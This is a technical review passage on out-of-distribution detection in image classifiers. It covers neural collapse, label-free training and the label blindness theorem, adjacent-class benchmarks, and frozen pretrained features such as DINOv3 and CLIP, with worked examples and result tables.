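Harun and colleagues used a network with three parts. An encoder computes features for transfer, a projector turns them into more tightly clustered features for detection, and a classifier converts those into logits. The design is meant to make the projector collapse while keeping the encoder from collapsing.

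For the encoder, they use differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. It falls to minus infinity if every class shrinks to a single point, so rewarding high entropy discourages collapse. The entropy is hard to compute directly, but the distances between neighbours give an estimate. After scaling each feature vector to length one, $\bar{z}_n$, they add this term to the loss with a weight of 0.05:

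$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \ne n} \lVert \bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i \rVert$$

An image whose nearest neighbour in the batch is 0.1 away contributes 2.3 to the sum, and one whose nearest neighbour is 0.01 away contributes 4.6. The penalty grows without limit as the distance shrinks. A batch of 512 images has about five from each of the 100 classes, so the nearest neighbour will often be of the same class, and pushing the two apart preserves variation within the class. The encoder also replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

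The projector has two layers whose weights stay fixed throughout training. Harun and colleagues set them to the same evenly spread arrangement that collapsed class means take. For width $D$, the basic matrix is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}} \left( I - \frac{1}{D} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} \right)$$

which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and rescales the result. Scaling the projector's output to length one encourages further collapse, as does label smoothing.

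The experiments used three kinds of network trained on the 100 ImageNet classes, including a small vision transformer, ViT-T. The detection tests used the energy score on eight other datasets, including photographs of birds, flowers and aircraft. The collapse measure in the table covers the first property, how tightly each class clusters, and lower values mean tighter clusters.

| Network | Features | Collapse measure | Transfer error | FPR95 |
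|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Standard | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-T | Standard | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-T | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-T | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

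In all three networks, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder, and it was better at detection but worse at transfer. The full method also beat the standard network on both tasks, while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy on the known classes. For ViT-T, transfer improved by a negligible 0.05 points.

However, collapse doesn't explain all of these results. The standard VGG17 and ResNet-18 had tighter classes than the new encoders, which should have made them better detectors, but they were worse. On ViT-T, the projector detected better than the standard network even though its classes were slightly looser. A VGG17 projector with one layer was slightly more collapsed (0.375) than one with two layers but detected worse, with an FPR95 of 87.4% compared with 65.1%.

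Tests of the separate parts on VGG17 had similar results. Training the projector's weights instead of fixing them raised FPR95 from 65.1% to 74.0%, so fixing them helps. But the standard network's FPR95 was much higher, at 94.9%, so most of the improvement came from other changes. Removing the entropy term raised FPR95 only to 67.5%. Restoring batch normalisation raised it to 69.5% and increased the transfer error from 41.9% to 52.0%, above the standard network's 49.5%.

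The standard networks are also a weak baseline, because their FPR95 of 90% to 97% with the energy score is about what a random score would get. Harun and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show how much of the projector's lead would remain if the standard networks used nearest neighbours instead.

### When tight clusters help

The projector's results seem to conflict with Krumpl and colleagues' finding that detection is worse when features are compressed, and with the earlier argument that domain feature collapse removes signs of novelty. Some of the conflict arises because the papers use similar words for different measurements. Harun and colleagues measure the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, while Krumpl and colleagues measure total variance and feature length, among other things. Halving every feature vector would cut the total variance to a quarter without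 changing the relative spread. If the classifier's weights stayed the same, halving would also shrink the differences between logits, but it wouldn't change a nearest-neighbour score on features scaled to length one.

The effect of tighter class clusters on detection also depends on where the features of the OOD inputs lie. Suppose a network has one feature, with cats centred at −4 and dogs at 4, and the detection score is the negated distance to the nearer centre. One group of unknown inputs falls between the classes, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If each known class has a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC is 0.88. If training reduces that standard deviation to 0.5 and the unknown inputs stay where they are, the AUROC rises to 0.999, because hardly any cats or dogs remain in the region between the centres.

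Suppose a second group of unknown inputs, such as wolves, has the same distribution of features as the dogs. The AUROC for separating wolves from dogs is then 0.5 whether the dog cluster is loose or tight, because tightening it compresses both groups equally.

Tightening the classes can also make detection worse. Suppose the loose network had a second feature, irrelevant to telling cats from dogs, on which wolves and dogs both had a standard deviation of 1 but wolves averaged 3 higher. A score based on that feature would separate wolves from dogs with an AUROC of 0.98. If the network tightens its classes by discarding that feature, which is called feature collapse, wolves become indistinguishable from dogs, and any score computed from the remaining feature has an AUROC of 0.5.

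So neural collapse should help detect unknown inputs that the network places between its class clusters, but not those it places within a cluster. We can't distinguish these cases by measuring collapse, because the measure uses only ID data. The dog images in Li and colleagues' work, which landed in the cat cluster of a network with 95% accuracy, are probably an example of the second case.

Harun and colleagues' encoder also fits this account. Its features contain more of the information a new classifier needs to recognise unseen classes, but the energy score is worse at detecting those classes from them. Garrepalli similarly found that the features contained information that max logit didn't use. Collapse may help a simple score by removing variation the score can't use, even though some of that variation would help a detector designed to use it.

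*Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, November 2026) shows a related problem in the scores. Its method leaves the network unchanged and moves each test image's features towards the regions that known classes occupy. This is meant to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, because ID images should already be close to those regions. But it can raise an OOD image's score more. If an ID image goes from 0.6 to 0.7 and an OOD image from 0.5 to 0.8, both look more familiar, but the OOD image now wrongly ranks higher.

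AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs, so if there are no ties, its change is

$$\Delta \mathrm{AUROC} = P(\text{pair corrected}) - P(\text{pair spoiled})$$

This identity holds for any two scores, including the scores of the same images before and after a change in training. Wang and Xiao chose one version of their method on ImageNet, where it raised AUROC from 0.718 to 0.729 on separate validation images. When they applied it unchanged to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, AUROC fell in all nine runs, with average drops of 0.004 to 0.014 per dataset. The class with the strongest pull stayed the same for every image they tracked, so the drop in AUROC didn't come from images moving towards the wrong class.

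Their method moves features after training, so it is only an analogy for neural collapse, but it shows why an average can mislead. In a separate test, Wang and Xiao pushed features slightly away from their class centres and compared how much the scores of ID and OOD images fell. Mean AUROC dropped slightly on all three of those datasets, even though OOD scores fell further than ID scores when averaged over all pairs, which would suggest an improvement. A small change in scores can reverse only pairs that were nearly tied, and among the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, the relative change was in the same direction as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs.

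## Training without labels and the features it leaves out

Training with class labels encourages a network to discard whatever doesn't help separate the known classes, so one possible remedy is to train it without labels. Labels are also expensive, and a detector that doesn't need them could learn from far more data. Self-supervised learning replaces labels with a surrogate task whose answers come from the images themselves. This encourages the network to keep the features the surrogate task needs, but they may not include those that distinguish a new class from the known ones.

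### Contrastive learning and rotation prediction

In contrastive learning, the surrogate task is to match altered copies of the same image. SimCLR, a widely used version, has three steps:

1. Make two copies of each image in a batch and alter them at random, for instance by cropping, flipping or recolouring them. These alterations are augmentations.
2. Compute a feature vector for every copy.
3. Adjust the network so that two copies of the same image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones.

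For a copy with features $z$, let $z^+$ be the features of its partner and $z_j$ those of the other copies in the batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z, z^+)/T}}{e^{\cos(z, z^+)/T} + \sum_j e^{\cos(z, z_j)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. Suppose $T$ is 0.5 and there are ten other copies, each with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to $z$. The loss is 1.10 if the partner's similarity is 0.9 and 1.70 if it is 0.5.

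If the network's features record colour and an augmentation recolours one of the two copies of an image, the copies' features become less similar and the loss rises. Training therefore pushes the network to ignore colour. Without recolouring, colour would be an easy way to match the copies, so training would favour features that record it. The choice of augmentations thus affects which differences between images the features record, and developers have to make that choice before they know what the OOD inputs will look like.

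Rotation prediction is a simpler surrogate task. The network receives an image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to predict the angle. It must learn what upright objects look like, for example that a dog's legs are below its body, but it doesn't need to learn the colour of the dog's fur.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) combined the two tasks. It trains the network to treat rotated copies of an image as different images, pushing their features apart, and to predict the rotation. Earlier work had found that treating rotated copies as the same image could harm SimCLR's features. Pushing the copies apart didn't improve the features for ordinary classification, but it significantly improved OOD detection.

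A network trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, with the other nine classes as OOD data, reached an average AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.884 for rotation prediction on the same network design. The AUROC ranged from 0.864 for cats to 0.991 for cars. So a network can detect unseen classes of the same dataset without labels, at least when the classes look as different as cars and dogs.

### The label blindness theorem

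Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that label-free training can leave out exactly the features that define the classes. They split each input into two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and assume that the answer to the surrogate task, $y_1$, depends only on $x_1$. Their theorem is that any representation $z$ that is sufficient for $y_1$ and minimises the information bottleneck loss satisfies

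$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

The reasoning is the same as for the domain feature collapse theorem, which came later from an overlapping group of researchers.

For example, let $x_1$ be the identity of the person in a photograph and $x_2$ their facial expression. If the network can solve the surrogate task by recognising the person, the expression is superfluous. With eight equally common people and seven equally common expressions, recording the identity takes 3 bits, and recording the expression as well would take another 2.8.

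A detector's ID data include only some of the expressions, and one might hope that this selection would make the network attend to expressions. A lemma rules this out. Because the two parts are independent, choosing photographs by expression doesn't change the distribution of identities, so the surrogate task stays the same. The corollary is that the features of a network trained on the selected photographs contain no information about expression. If $z$ depends only on identity, then

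$$p(z \mid \text{known expression}) = p(z \mid \text{unseen expression})$$

and any detection score computed from $z$ has an AUROC of 0.5.

The corollary has the same gap as the domain feature collapse theorem, because the loss doesn't limit how the network responds to expressions missing from the training data. But the gap probably matters less here. Mouth shape varies among the training faces, and a network that has learned to ignore the difference between a smile and a frown is unlikely to respond to a gasp.

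### Strict and approximate blindness

Yang and colleagues call it strict label blindness when the features contain no information about the labels. Because the surrogate task and the labels are rarely independent in practice, Yang and colleagues also define approximate label blindness, where the information is close to zero. Fano's inequality extends the argument to this case. If half the inputs are OOD and the features contain only 0.01 bits of information about which ones, every detector that uses those features is wrong at least 44% of the time.

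However, the approximate case has no fixed boundary, and the theorem can't be used to work out how much information a real network keeps. The two surrogate tasks also probably differ in how closely they meet the strict conditions. Rotation prediction comes close, because the angle is chosen at random, independently of the image's content. The most compact sufficient representation is just the angle, which takes 2 bits and contains no other information about the image.

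Contrastive learning demands more of the network, which has to tell each image from all the others in the batch. Any difference that survives the augmentations can help. If the batch contains two photographs of the same person, facial expression may help tell them apart. Expression is therefore not strictly independent of the task, although the network may not need it if hair, pose and background are enough.

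Yang and colleagues also conclude that no label-free method can work for every possible set of labels, because any compressed representation leaves out something that could serve as a label. The same limit applies to supervised networks, which weakens it as an objection to label-free methods. A fully compressed classifier of expressions would lose the person's identity, along with any details of expression that don't affect the known labels. In practice, the missing features matter only if detection depends on them.

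### The adjacent OOD benchmark

Common benchmarks can hide label blindness, because their ID and OOD images differ in many ways besides the class. A network that ignores expressions can still tell a face from a truck. Yang and colleagues therefore introduced the adjacent OOD benchmark, which takes both sets from the same dataset. They held out a random 25% of the classes, trained on the rest and repeated the experiment three times. They used three datasets:

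- **Faces:** about 36,000 photographs showing seven expressions, such as anger, fear and happiness.
- **Cars:** about 16,000 photographs in 196 classes, each defined by make, model and year.
- **Food:** 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes.

The supervised baseline was a ResNet-50 classifier with MSP. Two other ResNet-50s were trained without labels, using SimCLR and rotation prediction. Their detection scores were an image's distance to nearby training images and its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all the training data. Another label-free method covered parts of each image in a checkerboard pattern, used a diffusion model to fill them in and measured how far the result was from the original.

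The last method, CLIPN, is a zero-shot detector, which means it needs no training on the ID data. It builds on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and adds training on captions that describe what an image does *not* show. It still needs the names of the known classes, because it compares each test image with them.

The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method and score | Faces | Cars | Food |
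|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion, perceptual distance | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, MSP | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

The methods that used neither labels nor captions performed close to chance on faces and cars. SimCLR did somewhat better on food, but still much worse than the supervised network.

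The same kind of SimCLR detector was excellent at recognising images from a different dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.997 when the network was trained on faces, 0.981 on cars and 0.998 on food. Its features were useful for OOD detection in general, and its failure was specific to the unseen classes.

Label-free training also did better when the held-out classes looked more different. With a quarter of CIFAR-10's classes held out, SimCLR reached 0.776, compared with 0.853 for supervised MSP. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.702 and 0.783. Rotation prediction reached 0.714 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.481 on CIFAR-100. SimCLR may have done better than rotation prediction because telling individual images apart requires more varied features than detecting how an image has been rotated.

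These results don't prove that the information is missing from the features. Detection by distance can be close to chance even if the features differ in some direction, and Yang and colleagues didn't train an oracle to look for one. Their heat map showing that the SimCLR features respond only weakly to the mouth and eyebrows covers only one face. They also scored the rotation network by distances between features, whereas detectors of this type often use how well the network recognises the rotation.

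The supervised results are weak too. MSP had an FPR95 of 88% on faces, 89% on cars and 81% on food, compared with 95% for a random score. Detection was nearly useless without labels, and adding them improved it but still left it poor. A better score might have widened or narrowed the gap, but the benchmark included only MSP for the supervised network.

### Why CLIPN recognised cars but not expressions

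CLIPN beat the supervised network on cars and food with two of its three scores, but on faces its best AUROC was only 0.587. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in its training data. In examples from CC3M, the collection of captioned web images used to train CLIPN, they found that captions naming a car model or a dish usually came with a picture of it. But many images with the word "angry" in their caption showed no face at all, and one showed an angry fist. The model could therefore learn little from the word about what an angry face looks like.

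This account is plausible, but it rests on a few sample images. CLIPN may also struggle with the face photographs because they are small and grey, unlike most pictures on the web. Retraining the model with better captions for facial expressions would test the account directly. CLIPN's performance also depended on which of the three scores it used, with AUROC on cars ranging from 0.650 to 0.811.

A zero-shot detector can also fail because of the words it compares an image with, even if its features are good. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested this with 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. All eight zero-shot models had an FPR95 of at least 51%. One detector, NegLabel, compares each image with the known class names and a list of negative words. When that list consisted of the OOD images' true labels, NegLabel's FPR95 dropped to 6.0% with a strong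 image–text model. No real detector would have that list, but the result shows that the features contained most of the necessary information. CLIPN's failure on faces could likewise come partly from how it uses text.

### When labels help

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, studied what labels add to contrastive training. They describe the training data as a graph in which every augmented image is a point and similar images have strong links. Without labels, the strength of the link between two augmented images $x$ and $x'$ is

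$$\zeta(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{T}(x \mid \bar{x}) \, \mathcal{T}(x' \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

where $\mathcal{T}(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability that augmentation turns the original image $\bar{x}$ into $x$. Two images have a strong link if they could easily come from the same original. Labels add further links between images of the same class.

Contrastive training gives strongly linked images similar features, so where an OOD image falls among these features depends on its links to the ID images. Suppose the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. A Scottish Fold, a third breed, has links to both, and without labels the features of all three may overlap. Training with labels separates the two known breeds, which can leave the Scottish Fold outside both groups. A dog has so few links to the cats that its features are separate from theirs with or without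 labels.

Du and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much labels reduce the error of a linear oracle, a classifier trained to separate ID from OOD features. The bound is larger when the OOD images have strong links to the ID images, so labels should help most with near OOD data. It is also larger when, without labels, the ID images have few links to one another. But the bound compares upper limits on the errors with and without labels, not the errors themselves, so it doesn't guarantee that labels help in any particular case.

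Their experiments support the general pattern. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without labels, then trained the oracle on three quarters of the OOD data and tested it on the rest. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, AUROC was above 0.999 with or without labels. On CIFAR-10, which is near OOD, training with labels raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890.

They then trained the linear classifier on a separate collection of random images instead of the OOD data it would face. Labels now raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 0.123, to 0.677, four times the earlier gain. This suggests that the label-free features already contained much of the difference between the two datasets, and that labels mainly made this difference easier to find without OOD examples. The same might be true of the facial expressions, but two expressions differ much more subtly than most CIFAR classes do.

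### Later tests

In the later Domain Bench tests by Yang and colleagues, the frozen DINOv2, also trained without labels, was far better at detecting other domains than held-out classes. On held-out classes, its average AUROC with nearest neighbours was 0.651, compared with 0.783 for the supervised ResNet-50 with MSP.

An AUROC of 0.651 is well above chance, so DINOv2's features captured some of what distinguishes the new classes. The test is also indirect, because the theorem is about training on the ID data and DINOv2 learned from other images.

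The strongest evidence that label-free training can work on near OOD data comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. Without using class labels, they took frozen features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and measured each input's Mahalanobis distance from a single mean for all the ID data. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 0.864 with the smallest of three models to 0.970 with the largest. For 200 ImageNet classes against SSB-hard, a set of similar but unseen classes, it rose from 0.714 to 0.865.

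These results don't contradict the theorem, because training on a surrogate task with a huge, varied collection of images favors features that separate many kinds of object. But they show that the theorem's conditions can be far from met for the classes in common benchmarks. Barkley and colleagues' main tests don't cover different expressions on similar faces or different models of car, where label blindness would be most likely.

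### When adjacent classes matter

Yang and colleagues accept that label blindness is harmless in some uses. If a system only has to detect whether a patient has any disease, it doesn't matter that a new disease looks like a known one. A collection of Second World War aircraft can cover every class, since nobody will build new ones.

For most other systems, they argue that adjacent OOD inputs are unavoidable. They prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class, though that chance can be tiny. If a class makes up 1% of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about once in 23,000 tries. Their stronger argument is that real datasets aren't random samples and can't include anything that appears after their creation, such as a new disease or next year's car models.

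They suggest that a small amount of labelled data might be enough to break the independence between the surrogate task and the classes, but they do not say how much a detector would need.

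## What large pretrained models supply, frozen and fine-tuned

Responding to wings and wheels doesn't help a network trained only on cats and dogs, but it does help one pretrained on a broad collection of images. In the earlier two-feature example, $x_2$ was zero for every cat and dog. If the pretraining images include airplanes, $x_2$ varies and helps with the pretraining task, so pretraining favors keeping it. A network that keeps $x_2$ produces different features for a dog at $(1,0)$ and an airplane at $(1,4)$.

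A detector can use this difference while the network stays frozen, meaning that it gets no further training. The cat and dog features don't vary along $x_2$, so Mahalanobis distance gives that direction a very large weight. Detectors usually add a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the airplane's difference of 4 adds $4^2/0.0001$, or 160,000, to its squared distance.

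A detector built on a pretrained model still needs task data, though not necessarily labels, to determine which inputs count as familiar. Barkley and colleagues used the same frozen DINOv3-L, the largest of their three DINOv3 image models, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN each serving as the ID data in turn. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Mahalanobis distance flagged SVHN's house numbers with an AUROC of 0.983. With SVHN as the ID data, it flagged CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.000. The two detectors differed only in the mean and covariance of the ID features.

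A class can also be new to the task but common in pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 image classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. The AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that it varied much more, and it jumped for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, though they were hardly more or less accurate than similar models. These models had already trained on the "unseen" classes. That is an advantage if the new classes in deployment are ordinary objects, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to how well models detect classes that are also missing from their pretraining data.

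### The case for fine-tuning

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) gave early evidence in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that large pretrained models could improve near-OOD detection. They fine-tuned all the weights of models pretrained on a large image collection to classify CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 0.85.

| Model before fine-tuning | Accuracy | MSP, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
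|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 (a ResNet) | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| BiT R101x3 (a larger ResNet) | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 front end | 91.7% | 0.921 | 0.962 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.888 | 0.931 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.813 | 0.888 |

Broad pretraining alone was not enough. The larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than the plain ViT-B/16, but with Mahalanobis distance it misordered about twice as many ID–OOD pairs. Labels in pretraining also seem to have helped. DINO, which was pretrained without labels, did worse than the ViT whose fine-tuning stopped at a similar accuracy, though it still beat the earlier record.

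The paper became a standard reference for the view that near-OOD detection needs supervised fine-tuning. One of its plots shows the features of two known classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one unknown class, automobiles. The frozen transformer separated the three groups, but the automobiles' Mahalanobis distances were not clearly higher than those of the known classes until the model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

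A two-dimensional plot of three classes is weak evidence, but measurements from another experiment support the same point. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features, using the CIFAR-100 training images and a few labelled CIFAR-10 images. With one image per CIFAR-10 class, AUROC was 0.887 on frozen features and 0.987 on fine-tuned ones. With 100 images per class, it was 0.977 and 0.997. This classifier had seen examples of the OOD classes, so it is closer to an oracle than to an ordinary detector. Its success on frozen features with 100 images per class means that those features already contained most of the difference between the two datasets, and that fine-tuning mainly made the difference easier to detect.

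Fine-tuning can also remove useful information. In the Domain Bench tests described earlier, fine-tuning DINOv2 made it much worse at detecting images from other domains, so the domain filter uses a frozen copy.

A test on bacterial DNA is closer to real novelty. The known classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unknown classes were 60 discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters of unlabelled sequences, then fine-tuned it on the ten known groups. The pretraining data included sequences from other unfamiliar groups but apparently not from the 60 in the test. AUROC with Mahalanobis distance was 0.775, compared with 0.648 for a convolutional network without pretraining. Part of this large improvement may come from the change of architecture, and the result is still far below the 0.96 on CIFAR. One possible reason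 is that the image model's pretraining data included automobiles and dogs, whereas the DNA model's apparently didn't include the test bacteria.

### Frozen features without labels

In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues revisited the question with newer models, all frozen. They tested 59 pairings of a model with a detection task, 51 in vision and eight in language, without using class labels. For each pairing, they compared two quite different detectors.

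The first is the global Mahalanobis distance described earlier, which uses a single mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ for all the ID features $z$:

$$d(z) = (z - \mu)^{\top} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the small constant mentioned above, set to 0.0001.

The second, ReSCOPED, looks at the local shape of the distribution. It trains a small diffusion model, with about eight million parameters, on the frozen features of the ID data. This model estimates the gradient of the log-density, $g(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, which points towards more probable features. ReSCOPED then computes

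$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert g(z) \rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla_z g(z))}$$

The numerator of $T$ is large where the density changes steeply, and the denominator measures how sharply the log-density curves. For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $g(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2/d$, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $d$. $T$ is near 1 for typical samples, near 4 for a point twice as far out, and 0 at the centre. Real features are less regular, so ReSCOPED records which values of $T$ are common in the ID data and flags inputs whose values are rare. It can therefore reject a point for being too close to the centre, which the Mahalanobis detector never does.

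With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% on a frozen DINOv3-L. Fort and colleagues' two best fine-tuned transformers had reached 95.5% and 96.2%. Barkley and colleagues fairly call this a close match, although ReSCOPED still misranked about one and a half times as many pairs of ID and OOD images as the better transformer.

These results don't show that fine-tuning has stopped helping, because the two studies used different networks, pretraining data and detectors, and Barkley and colleagues didn't fine-tune DINOv3-L for comparison. Their results for an older frozen ViT-B/16 suggest that fine-tuning mattered a great deal for that generation. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the frozen model had an AUROC of 0.869 with the global Mahalanobis distance, while Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B/16 had 0.984 with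 a separate mean for each class. A frozen DINOv3-L reached 0.970 on the same pair.

There is good evidence that the features account for much of the performance. ReSCOPED adapts SCOPED by computing nearly the same statistic from a diffusion model of features instead of images. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SCOPED had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing, while ReSCOPED had 0.969 with DINOv3-L features.

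Most of the small-image tests are too easy to distinguish between good detectors. The global Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3-L scored at least 0.997 on seven of nine pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA (celebrity faces). The tests with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data are more informative because the OOD datasets SSB-hard and NINCO contain unseen classes that resemble the known ones.

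| Frozen model | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 |

The average gap between the detectors shrank from 0.093 on the smallest model to 0.037 on the middle one and 0.005 on the largest. Mahalanobis distance led on the smallest model and ReSCOPED on the middle one, so neither was consistently better. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve.

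Järve and colleagues suspected that their diffusion model failed on ImageNet-200 because it was too small or poorly trained. ReSCOPED's diffusion model is also small, and the ReSCOPED column shows that it did poorly on DINOv3-S features but well on DINOv3-L features. Järve and colleagues' choice of features may therefore have been a large part of the problem, although the two methods compute different scores.

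Larger or newer models were not always better. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.997 to 0.990 and then 0.983 with larger versions of DINOv3. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DINOv2 scored 0.952 and a DINOv3 model of the same size scored 0.923. The noise level at which ReSCOPED's diffusion model evaluates the features was chosen on a test of SVHN against CelebA, which is also one of the nine pairs. This probably matters little, since performance was near its best over a wide range of noise levels in all kinds of task.

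### How much error remains at scale

Li and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar test. They trained the linear oracle described earlier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of ImageNet-OOD images, using twelve models that ranged from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to the DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on 142 million images. The oracle's error fell extremely slowly as models grew, and was still over 5% with ViT-G/14.

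For every model, the best of six ordinary detection scores, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance, did worse than the oracle. Using the OOD data to choose the principal components for Mahalanobis distance closed much of the gap. Larger models therefore still had directions useful for detection that ID data alone didn't reveal.

Scale did help the simple scores. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of max logit fell from 80% with a ResNet-50 to 45% with ViT-G/14. But a detector that accepts nearly half of all unseen-class images would still be unusable in most safety applications.

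Converting Barkley and colleagues' results to the same measure of error, one minus AUROC, removes much of the apparent conflict:

| Features | Known classes | OOD data | Detector | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ReSCOPED | 5.7% |
| DINOv3-L | 200 of ImageNet | NINCO | Mahalanobis | 9.2% |
| DINOv3-L | 200 of ImageNet | SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 13.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 1,000 of ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD | Linear oracle | Over 5% |

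An AUROC of 94.3% and an error of over 5% are almost the same level of performance, so the disagreement is partly about what to call it. The oracle had an advantage because it was trained on OOD examples and Barkley and colleagues' detectors were not. But it also had five times as many known classes as the detectors did on ImageNet-200, which makes an unknown class more likely to closely resemble a known one.

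Some of the error on the CIFAR pair comes from mislabelled images and overlapping classes. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that a network trained on CIFAR-100 scored as most in-distribution. These included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer", and both animals are CIFAR-100 classes. Others were vans, which count as automobiles in CIFAR-10 and as buses in CIFAR-100. In an informal test with CIFAR-10 as the known data, a person reached an AUROC of about 0.96, slightly below the frozen DINOv3-L's 0.970.

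Detectors can converge and still fall short of an oracle, because two scores may agree closely while missing the same information. Barkley and colleagues didn't train an oracle, so their results don't show how much information DINOv3-L's features contain beyond what the two detectors use. The missing experiments are to train an oracle on those features for SSB-hard and NINCO, and to run the two label-free detectors on ImageNet-OOD.

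Researchers still dispute whether the leftover error is permanent. A linear oracle can't settle this, for the reasons given earlier, but Li and colleagues' evidence shows that scale alone reduced the error only slowly in models up to 2023. Neither of these two studies includes the same test on the newer DINOv3.

The classes in all these tests are also mostly ordinary objects and animals. Frozen DINOv2 had an average AUROC of only 0.651 on the held-out classes of Domain Bench's narrow datasets. The newer models haven't been tested on those datasets, so for now a user with narrow data should probably expect results closer to 0.651 than to 0.94.

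### Describing the known classes in words

Image–text models allow a user to define what is familiar with a list of names instead of a set of images. CLIP, the best-known example, trained on 400 million pictures with captions from the web. It has one network that computes features $u(x)$ for an image and another that computes features $t_k$ for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Training gives matching pictures and captions similar features. To classify a new image, the user supplies the class names, and CLIP turns the similarities into probabilities:

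$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\kappa \cos(u(x),\, t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa \cos(u(x),\, t_j)}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a scaling constant. Maximum concept matching (MCM), a zero-shot detector, uses the largest of these probabilities as its score.

MCM has the same weakness as MSP because its probabilities compare the known names only with one another. Suppose a photograph of a cat has scaled similarities of 25 to "cat" and 22 to "dog", and a photograph of an airplane has 18 and 15. Both get a probability of 0.95 for "cat". If the list also includes "airplane", and the similarity to that word is 15 for the cat photograph and 28 for the airplane photograph, the known names together receive over 0.9999 of the probability for the cat and less than 0.0001 for the airplane.

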